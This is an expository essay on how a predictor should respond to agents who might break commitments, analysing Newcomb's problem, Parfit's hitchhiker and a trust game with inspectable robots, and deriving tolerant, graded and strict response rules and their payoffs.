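# How a Predictor Should Respond to an Agent That Might Break Its Commitment

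## Predictors, commitments and small chances of breaking them

In decision theory and game theory, a predictor learns or estimates what another party, the agent, will do before deciding how to treat them. In many problems, the predictor rewards the agent for having a commitment, which is a policy the agent fixes in advance and may later want to abandon. For example, a lender lends money because they expect the borrower to keep a promise to repay it, but once the borrower has the money, repaying it only costs them money.

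Most discussions of such problems assume that the agent will definitely keep its commitment or definitely break it. The problem is harder when the agent will very probably keep it. If the predictor looks closely and finds a one in a hundred chance that the agent will break the commitment, it can withhold the reward, reduce it, or give it in full. Which of these makes sense depends on what agents do once they know the predictor's policy, and on whether the predictor would actually follow it.

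### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first wrote about it. Nozick restated it for a general audience in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A Being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. The Being has put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

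Each choice has a good argument for it. People who take only the second box almost certainly find the million, and people who take both almost certainly get $1,000, so taking one box has much better prospects. But the Being has already made its move, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever the second contains. Nozick counted 89 letters for taking one box and 37 for taking both among the first 148 from readers.

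Whoever is right about this, the temptation to take the extra $1,000 once the million is in place is enough to create the predictor's difficulty. Some of Gardner's correspondents planned to do their best to decide on one box while the Being was making its prediction, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit. The two sides also agree more than the letters suggest. Two-boxers typically accept that an agent could have secured the million by committing before the prediction, as the LessWrong wiki entry *Pre-Commitment* explains. They hold only that afterwards is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* makes the same point in causal terms: if agents commit before the predictor examines them, they directly cause it to fill the box.

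The second standard case has a more ordinary predictor. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The man stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he has to promise to pay later. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and the man spends the night in the desert.

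Deciding to keep the promise would get the man home, but Parfit argues that he cannot make that decision because he knows he will not pay: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." To make it, he would have to be a different sort of person, one who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him, and who would therefore get the lift.

The Arbital entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* gives the version that decision theorists now tend to discuss. A traveller is dying of thirst, and the driver wants $1,000, which the traveller would have to withdraw from a cash machine in town. Both are selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying facial expressions. Unlike Newcomb's Being, he has an understandable motive, since he only wants to avoid giving a free ride. He need not be infallible either, because for a traveller who values their life at $1 million,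 a rise of one percentage point in the chance of rescue is worth $10,000, ten times the fare.

In both cases the agent has to meet two conditions, which the LessWrong entry separates. The predictor must be able to read the commitment for it to earn the reward, and the agent must follow through for it to be binding. The agent may take a formal step, such as leaving a deposit or announcing the plan in public, but a good enough predictor doesn't need one, because it can work out what the agent will do from the agent's present state. Such a predictor can also read an imperfect commitment, and may see, for example, that the traveller would pay 99 times in 100.

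### The trust game

Neither story gives the predictor much to gain or lose, and Newcomb's Being has no stated interests at all. To work out how a predictor should respond, we need payoffs for both sides. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) provides them in a small trust game.

Bob approaches Alice with an investment. If she lends him $100,000, he will make a profit of $40,000. Alice can trust him with the money or walk out. If she trusts him, Bob can cooperate, which means splitting the profit evenly, or defect, which means keeping her $100,000. Bob does not act in person. He sends a robot that acts for him, and Alice may examine the robot before she decides. Alice is thus the predictor, and Bob, through his robot, is the agent. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are these:

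| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Kovařík and colleagues have in mind AI agents whose code another party might inspect or run in a test environment, but their results also apply to other forms of prediction. Alice pays a fee for the examination, 2 in their example, which the calculations here don't include.

In game theory, a strategy is a plan for choosing an action. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy gives each action a probability. For example, a robot that cooperates 99% of the time plays a mixed strategy. The deviation probability, ε, is the chance that an agent breaks its commitment. If the robot has committed to cooperating, its ε is 0.01.

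The expected payoff of an act is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit's own illustration is an act with nine chances in ten of bringing a benefit B and one chance in ten of losing twice as much. Its expected benefit is 0.9 × B − 0.1 × 2B, or seven-tenths of B. In the trust game, if Alice trusts a robot with deviation probability ε, her expected payoff is

20 × (1 − ε) − 100 × ε = 20 − 120ε,

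and Bob's is

20 × (1 − ε) + 100 × ε = 20 + 80ε.

Every percentage point of deviation therefore costs Alice 1.2 and earns Bob 0.8, for as long as she goes on trusting him.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the other party does. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. In the trust game without any examination of the robot, three pairs of strategies fail this test. If Alice trusts and Bob cooperates, Bob can gain 80 by defecting instead. If Alice trusts and Bob defects, Alice can save 100 by walking out. If Alice walks out on a Bob who would have cooperated, she could gain 20 by trusting him. In the only equilibria, Alice walks out and Bob would have defected, either always or often enough that she could not expect to gain by trusting him. Both of them get 0, although both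 would prefer the 20 they would each get from trust and cooperation.

Commitment can solve this problem. In a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes the commitment and plays a best response. Bob is the leader here, even though he is the one being examined, because his robot is fixed before Alice chooses and she adapts to it. If Bob could commit only to a pure strategy, he would send a robot that always cooperates. Alice's best response would be to trust it, and she and Bob would each make 20. But Bob can also commit to a mixed strategy, which makes small deviations a problem.

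### Predicting the action and predicting the probabilities

When an agent randomises, predicting its action means knowing which action it will take, even if it chooses by chance, while predicting its probabilities means knowing only how likely each action is. Kovařík and colleagues call these pure-strategy simulation and mixed-strategy simulation, and illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Alice plays against Bob's robot, which uses an internal random number generator to play each move a third of the time. She wins every round if she can predict the robot's action, but gains no advantage if she can predict only the probabilities.

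What Alice can predict depends on when the random choice is made. Bob could instead keep three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and pick one at random to send. Either kind of prediction would then reveal the move, because the random choice is over before Alice examines the robot. The same applies to trust. Suppose Bob wants to cheat one time in a hundred. He can roll a hundred-sided die at home and, if it lands on one particular number, send a robot that always defects, which Alice will catch. Or he can build the die into the robot, which rolls it after she has decided. Unless she can foresee that roll, she can learn only that the robot has a 99% chance of cooperating.

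If Alice can predict the action, she trusts the 99% robot only when it is going to cooperate and walks out otherwise, so she and Bob each expect 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. Bob would have made 20 with a robot that always cooperates, so he has no reason to build in the deviation. If Alice can predict only the probabilities and trusts the robot anyway, Bob expects 20.8. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer), assumed that the predictor learns the action. It found that such prediction makes possible equilibria that are better for both parties in games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. That finding does not carry over to a predictor who sees only the probabilities.

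An agent can limit the predictor to probabilities by using a source of randomness that the predictor cannot predict. An ordinary computer's random numbers may not be enough, since a capable predictor could reproduce the fixed procedure that generates them. A physical source, such as a quantum measurement, is safer. *Cheating Omega*, a LessWrong post about Newcomb's problem, proposes flipping a quantum coin twice and taking both boxes only if it lands tails both times. The predictor, called Omega in this version, must fill the box or leave it empty before the flips. If Omega acts on the more likely choice, it puts the million in, and the agent's expected payoff is $1,000,250, which is $250 more than an agent who always takes one box gets. Nozick anticipated this strategy. In his statement of the problem, the predictor, which he calls the Being, leaves the box empty if it predicts that the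 agent will choose at random.

None of this requires the predictor to make mistakes. An agent who deviates 1% of the time facing a perfect predictor is different from a fully reliable agent facing a predictor that errs 1% of the time, even if both cases produce the same record of broken expectations. *Cheating Omega* works through the case of a predictor that reverses its prediction one time in a hundred. An honest one-boxer then expects $990,000 and the coin-flipper expects $990,250. The predictor's errors lower both figures, but the gain from deviating is still $250.

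### A robot that cooperates 99% of the time

Alice examines Bob's robot and learns that it will cooperate with probability 99% and defect with probability 1%. She cannot find out which it will do this time. What should she do?

Given the robot Bob chose, Alice does better by trusting it, which gives her an expected 18.8, than by walking out, which gives her 0. But Bob chose the robot with some idea of how she would respond. If he knows that 99% is good enough, he has little reason to offer 100%, and he may wonder whether 98% would also be enough. So Alice's decision is better seen as the choice of a response rule, r(ε), which gives the probability that the predictor grants the reward (in the trust game, Alice's trust) for each deviation probability ε it might find.

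The comments under *Cheating Omega* contain versions of all three rules. One commenter suggested that Omega should leave the box empty unless the agent is certain to take only one box. This is a strict rule, with r(0) = 1 and no reward for any deviation probability above zero. Under a strict rule, Alice walks out on the 99% robot. Someone replied that nobody would ever get the million, since there is always some chance that the agent dies before choosing. The suggestion was then changed to require a probability of more than 99.95%.

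That amendment produces a tolerant rule, under which the predictor gives the full reward as long as the deviation probability is below some threshold. Such a rule can still be strict if the threshold is low. At 0.05%, Alice would turn the 99% robot away, but at 5% she would trust it exactly as much as a perfect one.

In another comment, Omega calculates the probability that the agent will take both boxes and removes that proportion of the money, so a 1% chance would leave $990,000 in the box. This is a graded rule, meaning that the reward falls as the probability of deviation rises, by enough to make deviation unprofitable. Alice cannot divide her trust in quite the same way, but she can use a random device to trust the robot with some probability below 1. An agent who cares only about expected money values a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and a certain $990,000 equally. How steeply r(ε) has to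 fall depends on how much Bob would gain by defecting.

Game theorists call a threat or a rule credible if the person who made it would carry it out when the time comes. A strict Alice who meets the 99% robot has to give up an expected 18.8 to keep to her rule, so Bob may doubt that she will.

The predictor's response can be called punishment if the word covers any loss the predictor imposes for predicted deviation, including a withheld benefit. The word can mislead, though, because whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on what it is compared with. A robot that defects 1% of the time also complies 99% of the time, so we can say with equal accuracy that Omega fines the agent $10,000 for each percentage point of deviation or pays it $10,000 for each percentage point of compliance. The box holds $990,000 either way under Omega's graded rule. Similarly, when Alice walks out, Bob is left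 with 0, which is a loss of 20 compared with the deal he hoped for but no loss compared with his position before he met her. Bob's incentives are the same under either comparison, because they depend only on how much more he gets from one robot than from another.

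## What an agent does when small deviations are tolerated

Under a tolerant rule, an agent who gains by deviating has a reason to deviate up to the threshold and stop there. The harm depends on what the predictor loses when the agent deviates. Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, has nothing at stake, while Alice in the trust game could lose $100,000.

### Betting on the likelier action

Omega can end up with a tolerant rule just by trying to guess right as often as possible. Suppose an agent uses a quantum coin to decide, Omega cannot foresee how the coin will land, and the agent will take one box with probability 3/4. Omega's best guess is that the agent will take one box, so it puts the million in. *Cheating Omega* compares this to predicting four draws from an urn with three purple sweets for every yellow one, where the best guess is purple every time rather than three purples and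 a yellow.

The two-coin strategy pays $1,000,000 in three of its four equally likely results and $1,001,000 in the fourth, so the average is $4,001,000 / 4 = $1,000,250. More generally, an agent who takes both boxes with probability ε, where ε is below 1/2, expects

1,000,000 + 1,000ε

dollars, because the million is there either way and the extra $1,000 comes with probability ε. The gain over always taking one box is $250 at ε = 1/4 and $490 at ε = 0.49, and it approaches $500 as ε approaches 1/2. Above 1/2, Omega bets on two boxes and leaves the million out, so an agent with ε = 0.51 expects only $510. An agent who can't set the odds exactly would be wise to stop a little short of 1/2, which costs only a few dollars.

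The coin-flipper keeps the $250 advantage even if Omega reverses 49.9% of its predictions, because the chance of finding the million is the same for every ε below 1/2.

However, the coin flips worsen Omega's record. Against agents who flip two coins, an otherwise perfect Omega is right 75% of the time, and as ε nears 1/2 it does barely better than chance. Later agents may use that record to decide whether to take one box. Judging by the record alone, taking one box is better only if Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time, so agents would have to deviate almost as often as the threshold allows to remove the incentive altogether. But a newcomer who sees a poor record can't tell whether Omega predicts badly or earlier agents were unpredictable. With many agents, the post suggests, this starts to look like a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent gains a little by damaging a reputation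 that all of them use.

### Does this change the problem?

Several commenters objected that the coin-flipper had "changed the terms of the problem" rather than beaten Omega. One argued that a being who can't predict dice isn't Omega, since the puzzle stipulates that Omega foresees the choice, just as the prisoner's dilemma stipulates that the prisoners can't escape. Another suggested that Omega could use quantum entanglement to link the box's contents to the coins, so that the million would be there only if at least one coin landed heads. The post's author replied that this would let Omega settle the contents after the flips, whereas the deal requires it to do so beforehand.

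The author then distinguished two games. Game A assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which both results of a coin flip happen, in different branches of the universe. The predictor foresees every branch perfectly, but it can fill the box only once, before the branches separate. It is right in more branches if it puts the million in. In Game B, the predictor does significantly better than chance but is not omniscient, and the agent has a randomiser that the predictor cannot predict. The author thought that an agent could in principle find such a randomiser against any physically possible predictor.

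The objection is correct about the standard problem. If Omega foresees the action itself, anyone who takes both boxes finds no million, even if they chose at random, and randomising only loses money. Nozick's rule against randomisers also prevents any gain from randomising. So the calculation doesn't show that ordinary one-boxers are missing out on $250.

A predictor who can learn only the probabilities must decide how to respond to an agent with a 75% chance of taking one box, and the usual statement of the problem doesn't specify a response. *Cheating Omega* has the predictor guess the likelier action. This is a tolerant rule with a threshold of 1/2, though it sounds neutral, and agents can exploit it whether or not we still call the game Newcomb's problem.

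### The threshold in the trust game

In the trust game, Alice's expected payoff is 20 − 120ε if she trusts the robot and 0 if she walks out. If she plays a best response to whatever robot she finds, she trusts it up to ε = 1/6, or about 16.7%. Bob's payoff is 20 + 80ε, so it rises with ε up to that point.

| Deviation probability | Alice's best response | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
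| 0 | Trust | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 1% | Trust | 18.8 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| 5% | Trust | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| 10% | Trust | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| 1/6 | Trust (indifferent) | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 20% | Walk out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bob therefore sends a robot that cooperates five times in six. Judging each robot on its own, Alice would be right to trust any that cooperates more often than this, yet she gains nothing on average from the one Bob sends. Compared with full cooperation, she loses 20 and Bob gains only 13.3. The other 6.7 is lost because the two share a profit of 40 when Bob cooperates, but when he defects he only takes money Alice already had.

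Bob has this advantage because he is the leader. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that being able to commit to a probability distribution over actions gives the leader an even stronger advantage than being able to commit to one action. Here, being able to commit to a distribution is worth 33.3 to Bob instead of 20.

At exactly 1/6, Alice is indifferent between trusting and walking out. Game theorists often assume that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, and *Pure or Unstable* (2026) sets out the standard definition of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which includes this assumption. Kovařík and colleagues adopt it too, but admit that it may be unrealistic, because Alice might break ties against Bob to push him towards a better offer. She would gain very little by doing this, because Bob could send a robot that defects 16.6% of the time. Trusting that robot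 is worth $80 to her, so she would strictly prefer it to walking out, and Bob would still make 33.28.

We can write the threshold for any predictor who chooses between trusting and walking out. Let G be what she gains, compared with walking out, if the agent keeps the commitment, and let L be what she loses if the agent breaks it. Trusting is at least as good as walking out when (1 − ε)G ≥ εL, so the threshold is

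ε* = G / (G + L).

Kovařík and colleagues write the same condition as ε* / (1 − ε*) = G / L. In the trust game, G is 20 and L is 100. Omega's threshold of 1/2 also fits the formula if a wrong guess is as bad for Omega as a right one is good.

The threshold depends on how much the predictor stands to lose, and the agent's own payoffs don't appear in the formula. If Alice risked losing 1,980 instead of 100, her threshold would be 1%. A predictor with little to lose is much easier to exploit. For example, the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker wants $1,000 for the ride. If the trip costs him $100 in time and petrol, then G is 900 and L is 100, and his best response is to pick up a traveller who will pay only one time in ten. He would then receive $100 on average, which just covers his costs.

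Alice would do better with a lower threshold if she could keep to it. If she turned away every robot above 5%, Bob would send a 5% robot and she would make 14. But to enforce this threshold she would have to turn away a 6% robot, which is worth 12.8 to her, and she would not do that if she always played a best response to the robot in front of her.

### When prediction has a price

So far Alice has learned the robot's probabilities without lowering her payoff. In the example from Kovařík and colleagues, examining the robot lowers her payoff by 2. They doubt that Bob could eliminate this loss. He could make the robot easier to understand, or even pay Alice to examine it, but she would always be tempted to save effort by examining it less thoroughly.

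The fee might seem to help Alice, since Bob has to leave her enough profit to make the examination worthwhile. After the fee, her payoff from trusting the robot is 20 − 120ε − 2, which falls to zero at ε = 15%. Bob might therefore stop at 85% cooperation, which would give him a payoff of 32.

However, Alice pays the fee before she decides whether to trust the robot, and she can't get it back. Once she has paid, she again compares 20 − 120ε with 0 and trusts the robot if ε is at most 1/6. So Bob can lower his cooperation rate to 100/120, or 83.3% (Kovařík and colleagues print 83.5%). At that rate, Alice ends up with −2 whether she trusts the robot or walks out.

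If Alice foresees this, she won't pay for the examination. Examining robots only some of the time doesn't help her either. She would trust a robot with a deviation probability of 1/6, or any more reliable one, after examining it. Whenever she trusts the robot, with or without an examination, Bob earns more from the less reliable one, and if she walks out without examining it, he gets 0 from either. He therefore has no reason to send a robot reliable enough to repay the fee. If Alice examines the robots he does have reason to send, she ends up with −2, when she could have walked out for 0.

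Without an examination, Alice and Bob are playing the original trust game, where Bob's robot would defect, so Alice walks out. The fee also hurts Bob, who would have made 33.3 if prediction were free. Any positive fee, even one dollar, has the same effect. Bob would rather send an 80% or 90% cooperative robot than get nothing. But an 80% robot is too unreliable for Alice to trust, and he can't convince her before she pays that he has sent a 90% one.

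Economists have found a similar problem in leader–follower models of markets, where one firm chooses first and its rival reacts. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower faces even a small cost to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were unobservable. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay to observe it, and if the follower isn't watching, the leader has no reason to stick to the plan.

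Alice faces this temptation too, because if she were certain that Bob's robot always cooperated, she would trust it without examining it. If she can predict the robot's action, there is still an equilibrium in which she examines it some of the time and both of them profit. No such equilibrium exists if she can predict only the probabilities, because Bob would then lower the robot's probability of cooperating to 83.3%.

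These results assume that everyone reasons perfectly. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value under models of bounded rationality such as quantal-response equilibrium, in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. I would be surprised if a one-dollar fee eliminated trust between real people.

### Why the collapse is general

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the result doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. Their theorem covers games with finitely many options in which the predictor moves first and the agent sees that move before responding. The agent may choose any response, even one against its own interest, unless another response would be better for both parties. In any such game, letting the predictor give up some of its payoff to learn the agent's probabilities creates no equilibrium in which both do better than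 they could without prediction.

The trust game meets these conditions, even though its table shows Alice and the robot choosing at the same time. The robot's choice matters only if Alice trusts it, so nothing changes if the robot sees her decision first.

The proof uses the predictor's maxmin value, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the agent does. For Alice this is 0, because she can always walk out. Let Alice and Bob now stand for the two parties in any game of this kind, and suppose that Alice sometimes pays to examine Bob's plan for responding to her moves. One of her moves is her best response to that plan. Bob can revise the plan as follows:

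- If Alice makes any other move, he responds in the way that is best for him. Because he never uses a response that both of them could improve on, this is also the worst response for her, and it leaves her with no more than her maxmin value.
- If she makes the move that was her best response, he mixes his responses so that she gets exactly her maxmin value.

That move is still a best response for Alice, so Bob can count on her making it when she examines him, and the revision never makes him worse off. In the trust game, the revision replaces a fully cooperative robot with one that cooperates 83.3% of the time. Alice then gets at most her maxmin value minus the fee. She could get the maxmin value without paying, so she doesn't pay for the examination in any equilibrium.

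The theorem no longer applies if the agent can't adapt its response to the predictor's move. For example, prediction can help both parties if Alice can trust Bob with less and the robot can't tell how far she trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues also find that prediction can help in some games where the parties must coordinate on one of several deals before trust becomes an issue. Even then, the equilibrium without trust remains possible. If Bob always sends the same robot and Alice knows which one, she would be paying to learn something she already knows.

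The theorem also assumes that Alice plays a best response to whatever she finds. If she could instead commit to examining every robot and trusting only those that always cooperate, Bob would send a fully cooperative robot, and she would make 18 after the fee.

### When tolerance is harmless

Tolerating small deviations does not harm a predictor that loses nothing from them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has no preferences among the possible outcomes, which is one reason Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* denies that the problem is a game in the game-theoretic sense. The coin-flipper's extra $250 therefore does not matter to Omega. Tolerance can be harmful if Omega has a goal. *Cheating Omega* considers an Omega that wants people to take one box. If they all pushed ε towards 1/2, almost half of them would take both.

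A predictor with more at stake can still tolerate deviations safely if agents have no reason to increase them. If Bob earned no more by defecting than by cooperating, he would gain nothing by defecting as often as Alice tolerates. Tolerance is also safe if agents don't choose their deviation probabilities with her rule in mind. Suppose robots come off a production line with a 1% chance of defecting, and the manufacturer ignores how Alice decides. She makes an average of 18.8 on each robot she trusts, before any fee. Under a strict rule, she would lose all of that without making the next robot any more reliable.

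Alice may not know which kind of robot she is facing. Suppose a fraction f of the robots come from the production line and the rest come from people like Bob, who adjust to her rule. If she can keep to a threshold of 1%, she makes 18.8 on every robot, because the robots from people like Bob also go up to 1%. If she can keep to a strict rule, she makes 20 on each of those robots and nothing on the production-line robots, for an average of 20(1 − f). The 1% threshold is therefore better for her if more than 6% of the robots come from the production line.

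## How large the penalty has to be

If a predictor can keep to a graded rule, deviating no longer benefits the agent once the reward falls faster than the agent's gain from deviating rises. The limits below show how fast the reward must fall. They come from simple algebra on the payoffs in Newcomb's problem and the trust game, not from a published result.

### The smallest cut in Newcomb's problem

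Suppose Omega can see only the agent's probabilities and puts the million in the box with probability r(ε). The extra $1,000 comes with probability ε, so the agent's expected payoff in dollars is

1,000,000 · r(ε) + 1,000 · ε.

If Omega always rewards an agent who is certain to take one box, that agent gets $1,000,000. Certainty is then the agent's best policy as long as, for every ε above zero,

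r(ε) < 1 − ε/1,000.

A 1% chance of taking both boxes is worth $10 to the agent, so the expected penalty has to be just over $10. Even for an agent who is certain to take both boxes, it only has to be a little over $1,000. Omega could leave the million in the box for such agents 99.8% of the time, and they would still expect to get $1,000 less than agents who take one box.

This small gap also explains why taking one box earns more on average as long as Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time. If Omega is right with probability R, it fills the box with probability R for one-boxers and 1 − R for two-boxers. The difference, 2R − 1, only has to exceed one in a thousand.

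Omega has no payoffs, so the table shows only the agent's expected payoffs. The proportional rule is r(ε) = 1 − ε, which takes away 1% of the reward for each percentage point of deviation.

| Deviation probability | Tolerant rule (threshold 1/2) | Smallest sufficient cut | Proportional rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | $1,000,010 | just under $1,000,000 | $990,010 | $10 |
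| 10% | $1,000,100 | just under $1,000,000 | $900,100 | $100 |
| 25% | $1,000,250 | just under $1,000,000 | $750,250 | $250 |

For a deviation that gains the agent $10, the proportional rule takes away $10,000 and the strict rule takes away the whole million. Both penalties are far larger than Omega needs to deter it. An agent that responds by removing the deviation loses nothing, since it then gets the full million under either rule. But an agent that cannot reduce its deviation probability to zero loses far more than deterrence requires.

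One advantage of a larger cut is that Omega doesn't need to know exactly how tempting the second box is. If the agent wanted the box's contents as much as it wanted $50,000, a cut designed for a $1,000 temptation would fail. The proportional rule would still work, as it does for any temptation worth less than the million.

### Where the strict and proportional rules come from

Nozick's rule against randomisers, a version of the strict rule, appears in an endnote to his 1969 paper, which first published the problem. It differs slightly from a rule about ε because it penalises a method of choosing. Someone who consciously randomises and takes both boxes one time in a million gets nothing, while someone with a 1% chance of changing their mind may escape the penalty.

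Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds the restriction unmotivated. He compares it to a rule that leaves the box empty if the agent uses logarithms while deliberating, and points out that people often randomise in games. But he also explains how randomising causes trouble. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart and bets on the more likely choice is right 80% of the time. A participant who knows she is in the first group can work out that the million is in the box. For her, the predictor is certain to be right if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes both, so she can take the extra $1,000 without losing the million. Neal thinks most discussions can ignore the matter because participants in the standard problem typically have no reason to randomise,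 but they do have a reason if the predictor bets on the more likely choice.

The commenter on *Cheating Omega* proposed removing money in proportion to ε, but the post's author objected that this was a new game, because the original deal allows Omega only to fill the box or leave it empty. Scott Aaronson's 2013 version, which Neal describes, avoids this objection by having the predictor put in the full million with the same probability p that the agent will take one box. The expected reward is the same as under the commenter's proposal, but a cautious agent would prefer a certain $990,000 to a 99% chance of a million, so Aaronson's version is a little harsher for such an agent.

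Matching the agent's probability p of taking one box also makes Omega less accurate, as Neal notes. The prediction and the choice agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Against the agent who flips two coins, that is 62.5%, compared with 75% for an Omega that always predicts the likelier choice. At p = 1/2 it is no better than chance. *Cheating Omega* raises the concern that punishing randomisers in this way would spoil Omega's record and so encourage later agents to take both boxes.

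The proportional rule looks less accurate against any particular randomiser, but it could well give Omega the better record, because the rule affects how agents behave. Agents lose money by randomising under the proportional rule, so those who respond to incentives always take one box, and Omega always predicts them correctly. If Omega instead bets on the likelier choice, these agents raise ε, their probability of taking both boxes, towards 1/2, and Omega's accuracy falls towards 50%.

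### The smallest cut in the trust game

In the trust game, r(ε) is the probability that Alice trusts the robot. Bob gets nothing if she walks out, so his expected payoff, in thousands of dollars, is

r(ε) · (20 + 80ε).

If Alice always trusts a fully reliable robot, Bob can get 20 by sending one. Any other robot is worse for him as long as r(ε) · (20 + 80ε) is below 20, or

r(ε) < 1 / (1 + 4ε).

The 4 is the 80 that Bob gains by defecting instead of cooperating, divided by the 20 he gets for cooperating. We can call this the temptation ratio, k. For another agent with the same kind of choice, the limit is 1 / (1 + kε). Alice's losses don't appear in this limit, just as Bob's payoffs don't appear in her best-response threshold.

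So Alice should trust the 99% robot slightly less than 96.2% of the time. She could draw a random number from 1 to 100 and walk out if it is above 96. If she can make a smaller loan, and profits and losses shrink in proportion, lending $96,000 instead of $100,000 has the same effect on expected payoffs.

The next table gives Alice's payoff first and Bob's second. Under the tolerant rule, Alice trusts any robot up to her best-response threshold of 1/6. The graded columns use the limit itself, so in practice both payoffs would be slightly lower.

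| Deviation probability | Limit on r(ε) | Tolerant | Graded | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| 1% | 96.2% | 18.8, 20.8 | 18.1, 20 | 0, 0 |
| 5% | 83.3% | 14, 24 | 11.7, 20 | 0, 0 |
| 10% | 71.4% | 8, 28 | 5.7, 20 | 0, 0 |
| 1/6 | 60% | 0, 33.3 | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

Each row takes the robot as given, but Bob's choice of robot depends on the rule. Under the tolerant rule he sends the robot in the bottom row, and Alice gets nothing on average. Under the graded and strict rules he sends the fully reliable robot, and they get 20 each. If a 99% reliable robot turns up anyway, the graded rule lowers Alice's payoff by about 0.7 and the strict rule lowers it by 18.8. Above 1/6 she would rather walk out every time, which also satisfies the condition. A negotiator can use the same arithmetic to decide how often to refuse an offer that asks for more than a fair share.

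The proportional rule, which was a thousand times harsher than necessary in Newcomb's problem, is too weak here. If Alice trusts each robot with probability 1 − ε, Bob's payoff is

(1 − ε)(20 + 80ε) = 20 + 60ε − 80ε².

Bob's payoff rises until ε reaches 37.5%, where he makes 31.25 and Alice loses an average of 15.6, so she would have done better never to deal with him. Even if she follows the proportional rule only up to 1/6 and refuses to deal beyond that, Bob will choose 1/6 and make 27.8, leaving her with 0.

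Cutting the reward in proportion to the deviation is enough only if k is at most 1, meaning that the agent gains no more by deviating than it gets by keeping its commitment. For a larger k, a simple alternative is r(ε) = 1 − kε, with a minimum of zero. In the trust game, Alice would reduce her trust by four percentage points for each percentage point of deviation. Bob's payoff would then be 20(1 − 4ε)(1 + 4ε) = 20(1 − 16ε²), which is below 20 for every robot except the fully reliable one.

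### Using test runs to set the penalty

Alice can follow a graded rule without calculating ε. Suppose she tests the robot once and trusts it only if it cooperates. A robot with deviation probability ε passes with probability 1 − ε, so a single test amounts to the proportional rule, which is too weak for this game.

If Alice runs n tests and trusts the robot only if it cooperates in all of them, it passes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Four tests are enough to make occasional defection unprofitable for Bob. The 99% robot passes all four 96.1% of the time, just below the limit of 96.2%, and Bob expects 19.98 from sending it. With three tests, he could still profit, because his best robot would defect 6.25% of the time and earn him an expected 20.6. In general, Alice needs at least as many tests as the temptation ratio k. This assumes that the robot makes a fresh random choice each time and can't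 tell a test from the real thing.

This takes very few tests. Four runs will usually miss a 1% chance of defection, but they only have to catch it often enough to cancel Bob's gain.

The result depends on Alice insisting that the robot pass every test. Suppose she instead runs three tests and trusts the robot if it passes at least two. The 99% robot then passes 99.97% of the time, because it would have to defect at least twice to fail. Bob's best choice is now a robot that defects about 32% of the time. He earns 34.6, and Alice loses an average of 14.2. Bob earns more than he does when Alice knows the robot's probabilities and plays a best response, because the majority rule often leads her to trust robots she should refuse.

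The same flaw does almost no harm when the temptation is weaker. If Omega ran three simulations of an agent and went by the majority, the agent's best policy would be to take both boxes about once in 6,000 games, for an average gain of eight cents. A single failure among the simulations doesn't change the majority, so raising ε slightly above zero adds almost nothing to the expected penalty. Neal finds a similar effect when a predictor relies on several imperfect simulations of a participant's thoughts, and concludes that the participant may do best by randomising.

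### Bonuses and penalties

Instead of penalising deviation, the predictor could pay for reliability. Suppose she pays c for each unit by which the agent's deviation probability falls below some baseline ε₀. The payment is

c(ε₀ − ε) = cε₀ − cε.

If the agent can't influence the baseline, the first term is a fixed sum and the second is a penalty of c per unit of deviation. An agent who has already decided to take part has the same reason to be reliable under either description.

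Someone still has to pay the fixed sum, and in the trust game it is large. Suppose Alice can't stop herself from trusting any robot with up to a 1/6 chance of defecting, but can sign a contract that pays Bob a bonus for a fully reliable one. Bob could make 33.3 without the contract and gets 20 from cooperating, so the bonus has to be more than 13.3. That leaves Alice with a little under 6.7, which is better than the 0 she would otherwise get, and full cooperation raises the total from 33.3 to 40. But if she could enforce a penalty, she would keep 20, because she would never have to impose a penalty that worked, whereas she has to pay the bonus every time Bob complies.

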